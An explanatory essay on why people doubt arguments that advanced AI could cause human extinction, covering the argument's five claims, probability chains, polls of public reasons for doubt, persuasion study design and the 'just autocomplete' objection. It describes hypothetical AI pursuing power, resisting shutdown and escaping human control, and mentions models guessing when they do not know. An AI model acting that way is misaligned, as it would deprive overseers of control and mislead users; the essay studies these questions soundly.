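# Why people doubt arguments about AI risk, and what changes their minds

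## What is the AI risk argument, and how can persuasion be measured?

The AI risk argument is that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The mathematician I. J. Good contributed one part of it in 1965, the idea of a machine that repeatedly improves its own intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, announced in 2023 that he would leave Google, partly out of concern about such dangers. Many people, including many AI researchers, reject the argument. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has called it "very unlikely and speculative". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), who quote her remark in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point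 out that skeptics have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and posts, so few scholarly statements of it exist.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of power from which humanity never recovers. A person's risk estimate, often called P(doom), is the probability they give to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Skeptics think this risk is very small or does not deserve priority, though they may well think AI is harmful in other ways. The concerned think the risk is large enough to require action now. The two camps do not always mean the same event. Swoboda and colleagues reserve the term for extinction, while Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also counts a future in which people survive but have no control over it. Someone could reasonably give those two outcomes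 quite different probabilities.

### Five claims, and what each objection denies

The argument comes apart into five claims:

1. Developers will build AI far more capable than people.
2. Some of it will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Those goals will conflict with human interests, and developers will not fix this in time.
4. Such AI could gain enough power to prevail.
5. People will not stop it before the damage is permanent.

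Researchers call the problem in claim 3 misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Most of the familiar objections are to one of the five claims.

| Objection | Claim it denies | The thought behind it |
|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete" | 1 | A program that predicts the next word will never outthink people |
| "It's too far off" | 1 | Such machines are centuries away, if they ever come |
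| "It has no desires" | 2 | A machine that wants nothing pursues nothing |
| "We program it" | 3 | Engineers choose the goals and can correct them |
| "It has no body" | 4 | Software cannot overpower people in the physical world |
| "Switch it off" | 5 | Someone can always pull the plug |
| "Misuse is the real risk" | None | People who use AI for bad ends are the greater danger |
| "Other problems matter more" | None | Attention belongs to harms that are already here |

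The last two objections are about which risks should take priority. A person can think all five claims are fairly likely and still be more concerned about terrorists with AI tools, or about biased algorithms. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse and misaligned goals as separate routes to extinction because they rest on different assumptions. An AI model could help a small group design a pathogen without having general intelligence or any goals of its own. Proving that a machine might resist shutdown therefore doesn't address the concerns of someone who worries about misuse.

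In conversation, people tend to combine several objections. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, has argued that evolution gave humans their drive to control others, that nobody has reason to build such a drive into a machine, and that engineers good enough to make a powerful robot would hardly be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, puts this under a single heading, but the point about drives disputes claim 2 and the point about engineers disputes claim 3, so a reply to one doesn't answer the other. Philosophers usually make narrower objections. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines one support for claim 3, the thesis that very different goals would lead an agent to seek power, and argues that the leading defenses of this thesis are too weak to establish what claim 3 requires.

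Another objection, not on the list, comes from people who accept that AI would displace humanity but think this would not be bad, because the successors would be more advanced. Carlsmith addresses this objection with an extra premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and gives that premise a 95% probability.

### A worked example

Two invented people show how the claims combine. Each gives every claim a probability on the assumption that the claims before it are true.

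| Claim (invented figures) | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Far more capable AI | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2. Long-term goals | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3. Conflict that nobody fixes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4. Enough power to prevail | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5. Nobody stops it in time | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product | about 18% | about 0.11% |

The rule is the ordinary one for a chain of conditions, where the upright bar means "given":

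P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

These two people agree about claim 1 and differ by at most a factor of six on any other, yet one product is 168 times the other. (The research project AI Impacts gives 0.4% to 5% as examples of median estimates among researchers, forecasters and similar groups, which would fall between them.)

Suppose the concerned person now makes a sound argument for claim 2, and the skeptic accepts it and moves from 0.4 to 0.8. The skeptic's product doubles, from 0.11% to 0.22%, but the skeptic is still a skeptic. Claim 2 is therefore not a crux for this person, where a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Most of the gap between the two people's products comes from claims 3 and 4. If the skeptic adopted the concerned person's figures for both of those and changed nothing else,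 the product would rise to about 3.9%.

The skeptic's 0.1 for claim 4 is the chance that AI could overpower humanity if developers have already built systems far more capable than people, those systems pursue long-term goals, and those goals conflict with human interests and nobody has corrected them. These conditions are easy to forget, and someone who answers with today's world in mind will probably put the figure too low.

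Carlsmith assigned probabilities to six premises about the years up to 2070: that the relevant systems become feasible (65%), that there are strong incentives to build them (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40%), that some of the dangerous ones seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%), that this escalates until nearly everyone is disempowered (40%), and that such an outcome is a catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these gives about 5%, though by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%. Using low and then high figures for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith cites this range as a reason not to rely on the estimate.

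### Is a chain the right form?

Some skeptics doubt the argument because it depends on a long chain of steps. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that the disaster would not happen if any one step failed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this kind of reasoning can make any outcome look unlikely. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near one half, so *n* steps give roughly 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject: 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. The same method can make survival look unlikely. If survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, then modest probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give humanity a 22.5% chance.

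Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, gives a neater example in a reply to a skeptical book review. To survive a century of superintelligent AI, people must survive each year of it. If the chance of surviving each year is 99%, the chance of catastrophe over the century is 63%. The example, which Harms does not offer as an estimate, shows that careless multiplication can make catastrophe look likely as easily as unlikely.

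Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to go a certain way (a person wins the lottery, and then lightning strikes that person during a shark attack), and that the skill lies in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties are. His estimates and Soares's seem to differ because the two assign different probabilities to the premises, not because of how many premises there are. Soares gets 77% from a three-premise version of the argument and about 69% from the six-premise version. Carlsmith gets about 5% from both, though he made some deliberate effort to keep them consistent.

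The objection that a chain describes only one way to reach disaster, when there may be several, seems harder to answer. AI Impacts lists ten arguments, and only the first closely resembles the five claims. In others, people hand decisions to better decision-makers until they have lost control of the future, or competition pushes everyone toward results that nobody wants, or AI spreads access to catastrophic weapons. Harms adds the possibility of routes that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith accepts that the product is a lower bound, but would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, and leaves misuse out of the estimate. Nobody can simply add up the risks from the ten arguments either, because AI Impacts says many of them describe the same scenarios in different terms. The chain is useful for finding where two people disagree, but doubtful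 as a way to calculate the total risk.

### Catalogs of objections

Lists of objections to machine intelligence predate the debate about its risks. In the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machines, Turing (1950) answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. None concerns danger, but several have since been reused in the debate about risk. One is that machines cannot be conscious. Another is Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A third, which Turing named "Heads in the Sand", is the hope that machines will never think because the consequences would be too dreadful. Turing thought this objection too weak to need refuting and recommended consolation instead.

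Yampolskiy drew on that list and later ones to sort about 35 objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. An extension by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, arranges them by the kind of mistaken thinking that supposedly lies behind each, such as an illusion about time or the inference that uncertainty about a risk means there is no need to worry. Headings like these assume that the objections are wrong before examining them, and many of the replies in the 2021 catalog are only a sentence or two long. The catalogs are useful for looking up which objections skeptics raise, but they are a poor guide to how strong those objections are.

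Yampolskiy holds that education is the remedy for doubt, because an intelligent person could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and stay unconvinced. Turing was more cautious. After one reply, he said he did not expect it to silence his critic. Testing these expectations requires giving people the arguments and recording how they respond.

### What a persuasion study needs

The simplest design is to ask people for their risk estimate before and after presenting the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports this comparison for the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University, where the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This design cannot show how much of the change the argument caused, because the mood of the room could also shift the median, as could differences between the people who filled in the first survey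 and those who stayed for the second. An audience with a starting median of 50% also has few skeptics in it, so the result offers little evidence about what changes their minds.

A control group deals with much of this. Researchers randomly assign people to see either the message or something else, so that on average the groups are alike, even in ways nobody measured. The effect of the message is the change in the group that saw it minus the change in the control group. For example, if scores rise by 8 points among people who read an essay and by 3 points in the control group, the essay's effect is 5 points.

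The effect an experiment measures depends on what its control group receives. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the baseline was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which never mentioned existential risk. Because the baseline group also read about AI safety, a difference between the groups would point to the content of the warnings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), all participants talked with a language model that was trying to change their views, and a randomly chosen group first read a caution about it. Comparing that group with the rest measures the caution's effect, but not how persuasive the conversation was.

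People's answers just after reading an argument may change within a week, so a good study asks them the same question again weeks or months later. It must also ask the control group again, because news in the meantime can change everyone's views.

Demand effects are harder to exclude. A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because respondents guess what the researcher wants to hear. Someone who is asked about extinction just after reading an essay on it can easily guess. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who raised their risk estimates also tended to become more confident, and treats this as a sign that they had really changed their minds. That may be right, but respondents who wanted to please the speakers might also have raised both answers. To reduce demand effects, researchers can mix the key question with unrelated ones or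 present the follow-up as a separate survey. They can also give some people a message with the same obvious purpose but weaker content.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI system that tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. In one version, the researchers told the system to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, and only this version performed clearly differently from the standard one. This suggests that evidence is what changes people's minds. It also counts against the explanation that participants were just being polite, since they would presumably have been as polite to the system that gave no evidence. Asking people to elaborate on a belief before they rate it might inflate the first rating and exaggerate the later fall, so the researchers had one group give its rating first. Belief in that group still fell by about 10 points, much as in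 the standard version. This check guards against an effect of question order, but not against participants' wish to please.

Studies also differ in whether they measure changes in belief or how much people like a message. A belief has changed if someone gives a different risk estimate or a different answer on one of the five claims. People can call a message convincing, clear or well written without changing their beliefs. AI Impacts invited readers to vote on whether they found each of its ten arguments compelling, which caused confusion. In the discussion, one participant had meant the question as "what would your risk estimate be if you had seen only this argument?", and thought that another had taken it to mean how much the argument changed their mind.

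People's willingness to act can be higher or lower than their belief in the risk would suggest. The reviewer Harms was replying to put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 2.6%, but thought that was high enough to urge readers to look for jobs in alignment research. Someone else might say 20% and do nothing. Surveys usually measure willingness to act by asking people what they intend to do or which policies they support. Their answers are weaker evidence than a donation or a letter to a legislator, because saying yes takes no money and little effort.

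## What reasons do members of the public give for doubting it?

In 2026 polls, between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans said they were not concerned that AI might end humanity, a range partly due to differences in wording. Pollsters also ask how likely people think this is and how much priority it deserves, and the answers differ so much that no single figure gives the number of doubters. All of the polls sampled Americans, so the figures may not hold for other countries.

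### Concern, likelihood and priority

In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned, 38% were not very or not at all concerned, and 18% were unsure. The share who were concerned had hardly changed since 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults almost the same question and 46% were concerned. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73% were concerned and 25% were not. Quinnipiac asked about future AI that could potentially threaten human survival, and it is easier to be concerned about a potential threat than about a forecast. Its poll also followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

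Concern has also risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports later figures of 61% and 44%.

"Concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, pointed out that respondents might take it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In its own poll that April, the organization asked about everyday worry instead, and estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. YouGov's results also suggest that people answer loosely. When it asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, which is lower than the figure for AI. It should be at least as high,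 since anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that some technology will. The difference is small enough to be chance, but some of the concern about AI may be a general unease about technology.

Estimates of how many people think extinction is likely vary even more. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called it likely in a poll from May and June 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a September 2026 Public First poll for *Politico* that asked people to grade the risk, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*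 (2026). One person might call a 5% risk moderate while another calls it unlikely, so these polls don't show how probable the public thinks extinction is.

Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. A YouGov poll from about the same time set no limit, and 44% called extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. The two polls used different answer scales, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

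Most people doubt that AI is a priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction left it out, and they made up a quarter of all voters polled. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters that June to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 32%, and AI did not have its own category in the results, although climate did with 1%.

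People give AI much more weight when they aren't asked to rank it against other issues. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About eight in ten thought the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the share who thought AI was moving too quickly at 63% in February. A voter can hold both views and still vote based on grocery prices, so leaving AI out of their top two issues is weak evidence that they reject the AI risk argument.

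### What people who disagreed wrote in 2023

Polls with fixed answers show how many people doubt, but not why. The most detailed record of reasons is from 2023 and concerns a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In a first survey, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

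For the follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new US respondents through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement and then briefly explained their rating. About 31% (342 people) disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, and another reviewed the results and coded the answers again. An answer could count toward several themes.

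| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example | Which of the five claims it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" | None |
| It will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" | Unstated |
| Not yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" | 1, for the present |
| Under our control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" | 3 or 5 |
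| Benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" | None |
| Not capable | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" | 1 or 2 |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" | Unstated |
| No body | 0.6% (two people) | AI could not do it "without a physical body" | 4 |

The most common objections were about priority and timing. About half of the people who disagreed mentioned at least one of these (36 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7%, subtracting the 7.9% who mentioned both). The objections that experts argue over most, such as whether a machine without desires could be dangerous, were rare. At most 14.4% of those who disagreed, or about one in seven, mentioned control, capability or AI's lack of a body.

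That comparison may understate how common the expert objections are, because the 23.4% who denied that AI would cause extinction mostly gave no reason. Some of them may have been thinking that AI could be switched off or that it has no desires. One of the few who explained themselves thought that governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue machine. Experts who accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that it will escape human control also put misuse first.

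People who answer "not yet" also leave much of their reasoning unstated. Rethink Priorities found that many people thought the weakness of current AI was enough to show that nobody need worry about it now. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down a text message reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Concluding from this that "it should not be a priority" requires at least two further premises, that AI will not become dangerous soon and that people could deal with it quickly once it did. Respondents may well have believed both. People worried about AI risk would dispute the second in particular, since safety research might take longer than the warning allows.

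Some of the people who mentioned benefits disagreed with the statement because they thought the good would outweigh the harm, and others because they disliked the gloom. One disagreed despite wanting AI controlled like nuclear weapons. A belief in AI's benefits does not by itself contradict any of the five claims, because a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

### Did the statement invite the commonest reply?

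The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many of the people who named other priorities were responding to that comparison. Rethink Priorities suggests that people could read "alongside" to mean that AI is as important as the other two, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be included in a portfolio of risks. Someone who read it the first way could disagree with the statement and still want governments to act on AI. The statement also compares AI with risks that many people take seriously. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 26% a pandemic.

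The statement's wording probably raised the 36% somewhat, but it can't be the whole explanation. Many respondents brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. In Rethink Priorities' separate poll from April 2023, which made no claim about how AI ranked, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and only 4% picked AI. The low priority that voters gave AI in 2026 also suggests that people rank other concerns higher without being prompted by the statement.

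Among disagreers below the median age, 43.3% gave this reason, compared with 27.8% of those above it. If age made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in a thousand. The median was 30, so "older" here includes people in their early thirties. Rethink Priorities thought the gap made sense because so many of these answers named climate change or other progressive causes, but acknowledged that this explanation came after the fact and that the result should be checked in a larger sample. Older disagreers were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), but this difference was barely statistically significant. The sample was not weighted to match the US population, so these percentages describe the respondents better than they describe American doubters in general.

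### Stated reasons and real causes

A more basic problem is that people may not know why they disagree. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents' explanations could be rationalizations of a reaction they had already had. Suppose someone reads the statement and immediately feels that the idea is silly. When asked why, they see that the statement mentions nuclear war and write that nuclear war is worse. That answer may be sincere, and even a good argument, without being what caused the disagreement.

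The reason a person gives may also be a real cause of their doubt, but only one of several that would each be enough for them to disagree. For example, someone might think that AI is far off, that engineers control it and that climate change is more urgent, but write down only one of these. A sound rebuttal of that reason can fail to change a reasonable person's answer because the other two remain. Rethink Priorities calls such judgments over-determined.

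A belief can also matter a great deal but hardly appear in the table, because people often omit what seems too obvious to state. The researchers coded only what people explicitly wrote, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction, although it seems to imply one. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 33% thought that AI systems probably or definitely would not develop consciousness. If a similar share of the people who disagreed in 2023 thought so too, most who held that belief didn't mention it.

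Embarrassment might distort the answers too. In the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some people may have hidden a belief they thought would make them look unhinged, and been more candid when guessing about others. Or people may have overestimated how worried everyone else was. Rethink Priorities could not tell which explanation was right.

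An experiment could test whether the reasons people give for disagreeing are what cause them to disagree. Researchers could show some people the CAIS statement and others a version without the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war. If fewer people in the second group disagreed, the comparison was causing some of the disagreement. If just as many disagreed but gave other reasons, people were citing the comparison even though it didn't cause their disagreement. Rethink Priorities recommended message tests of this general kind, along with longer interviews with follow-up questions.

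### Has the mix changed since 2023?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 coding with a new sample. The closest study is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), for which 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions in March and April. Their most common worries were weak regulation, job losses and misinformation. Slingshot asked about AI in general and did not ask why people doubted that it could cause extinction, so its results can't be compared with the earlier shares. But they fit the idea that most people think first about more immediate harms.

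YouGov's spring survey, which used closed questions, gives little sign that the "not yet" objection has faded as the technology has improved. Respondents compared AI with professionals at various tasks, now and in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better and 28% expected it to be better in ten years. The figures were 34% and 37% for creating software, 22% and 31% for diagnosing illness, and 47% and 45% for translation. People who expect AI to barely improve in the next decade have little reason to prepare for something much more powerful. Yet 54% of the same sample thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so eventually, which suggests that many of them think this is a long way off.

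Many people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People who chose misuse may still worry about autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

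In Public First's September poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are marketing their products by making them seem more powerful, while about half thought the leaders believed what they said. This suspicion is not among the 2023 themes, but respondents that year had to think of their own reasons, while the pollsters in September offered this one, so the difference does not show that the suspicion is new or growing. People who hold it doubt the speaker, so more evidence for any of the five claims may not persuade them if it comes from the same companies.

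## Is "it's just autocomplete" a good objection?

People who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" are comparing it with the phone feature that suggests the next word. The comparison accurately describes how developers begin to train a language model. But people use the slogan to make at least three objections: that a chatbot can only recombine its training text, that it doesn't understand anything, and that it is too unreliable or too far from human ability to matter yet. All three dispute claim 1 of the AI risk argument, that developers will build AI far more capable than people.

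### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage of *T* tokens is the product of these probabilities, each one given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose the passage so far is "The kettle is", and the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "hot", 0.3 to "on", 0.2 to "boiling" and 0.1 to everything else combined. If the training text continues with "boiling", the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "boiling" gets a slightly higher probability after similar passages. The usual measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave "boiling", here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. It would fall to 1.39 if that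 probability rose to 0.25. To write text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

This kind of training helps explain some odd failures. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The problem dates from 1939, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Cook recounts in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that a couple of days later, when asked about the conjecture, Claude insisted that nobody had found a counterexample. Its training text presumably predated the discovery, so it repeated what mathematicians had written until then. After Claude produced a new result on the Riemann zeta function that August, Anthropic reported that the model had at first been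 skeptical of its finding, possibly because of what its training had taught it about hard problems and the limits of AI.

Training a model to predict text can teach it more than which words go together, because training favors whatever internal process gives better predictions. No model can memorize the answer to every possible multiplication, so one that reliably completes problems like "4,817 × 396 =" needs some way to multiply.

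Prediction is also only the first stage. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a task, let it make many attempts and score each one. They then adjust the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The quantity they try to increase is the average score:

J = E[R(x, y)]

Here *x* is the task, *y* is the model's attempt and *R* is the score. For a programming task, *R* might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If two of eight attempts pass, training makes the choices in those two more likely, even if no human programmer would have made them. After enough of this training, the model's probabilities depend on what has earned high scores and no longer estimate what a person would write next. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much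 of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Developers also connect models to tools. When the model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the passage, and the model continues from there. It can run a program, read the error message, change the program and try again, for hundreds of steps. The model still produces one token at a time, but the end result may be working software or a change to someone's files.

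### Can it only recombine its training text?

This objection goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings together pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. The paper was mostly about the drawbacks of ever larger models. It recommended weighing their environmental impact and financial cost first, and choosing training data carefully instead of taking in everything on the web. It became famous partly because Google fired Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, in a dispute over the paper (described in Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*). Developers trained the models of that time, such as GPT-3, almost entirely by prediction, so the description fits them better than it fits the models of 2026.

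A fair test is whether a model can produce something correct that was not in its training text. Claude did so in December 2026 with the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat piece of the space that the rule maps into itself. For example, rotating three-dimensional space leaves the axis where it was. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, must have a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

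*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate proof-checking programs, all of which accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a broader class. Finally, they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, and the proof failed as it should.

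Claude could not have copied this answer. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite, that every such operator has an invariant subspace, so a system that repeated the recent literature might well have got it wrong. The success was not isolated, since the Jacobian counterexample had come in July. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) also reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic said he had solved another famous problem with Claude's help.

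A skeptic could reply that Claude still recombined known techniques, perhaps including some from the Banach-space examples. That may be true, but it is also true of most human mathematics. The proof does more than reproduce passages with small changes, so "recombining" would have to include putting known ideas together in ways that settle famous open problems. A system that can only recombine in that sense may still be extremely capable.

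Performance on longer tasks is another kind of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A project that would take an engineer several days involves many decisions that depend on what went wrong earlier, and a model seems unlikely to get through it by stitching together remembered passages.

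The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months (METR estimates 3.6). This growth rate seems better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

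Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive than it looked, but the growth since March 2025 has been in the range where longer tasks are harder.

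### Does it matter whether it understands?

The word "understand" can mean something that shows in behavior. A student who has memorized a method without understanding it will fail when the teacher changes the problem. If a language model lacks understanding in this sense, it should fail in the same way. The objection is then a prediction about what the model cannot do, so capability tests can settle it, and recent results in mathematics count against it.

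Understanding can also mean something inward, such as a conscious grasp of what words refer to. A model might lack this and still perform just as well. The objection may be right in this sense, but that wouldn't make the model safe, because harm depends on what a system does. IBM's Deep Blue presumably understood nothing about chess when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A lack of understanding might even make a capable system more dangerous, if it led the system to carry out an instruction in a way that any human assistant would have known was not intended.

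Whether AI has an inner life matters for other questions, such as whether people owe it anything. That may be why the objection feels more important to arguments about AI risk than it is.

### Is it too unreliable, or too far off, to matter yet?

"Not yet" was among the most common reasons Americans gave in 2023. It deserves more attention than the other two objections because much of the best evidence for it is recent.

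The most developed version is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must still build useful products with it, and people and organizations must change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users and regulators want evidence of reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI may never be far more capable than people at the skills that matter for taking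 power, and people will have time to correct problems as they appear.

Unreliability is easy to find in current models. In fall 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they don't know a fact. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%. These rates exclude correct answers, so a model that answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and had a rate of 59% would have given 236 wrong answers and admitted 164 times that it did not know. That is still a flaw in a system that people might trust with important decisions.

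Models are also weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that this was no surprise. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

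OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of agents show a similar pattern. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Fortune (2026) adds that a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

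Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. Naam looks at the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarizes the result as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam also found that the length of task agents could complete in practice at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied.

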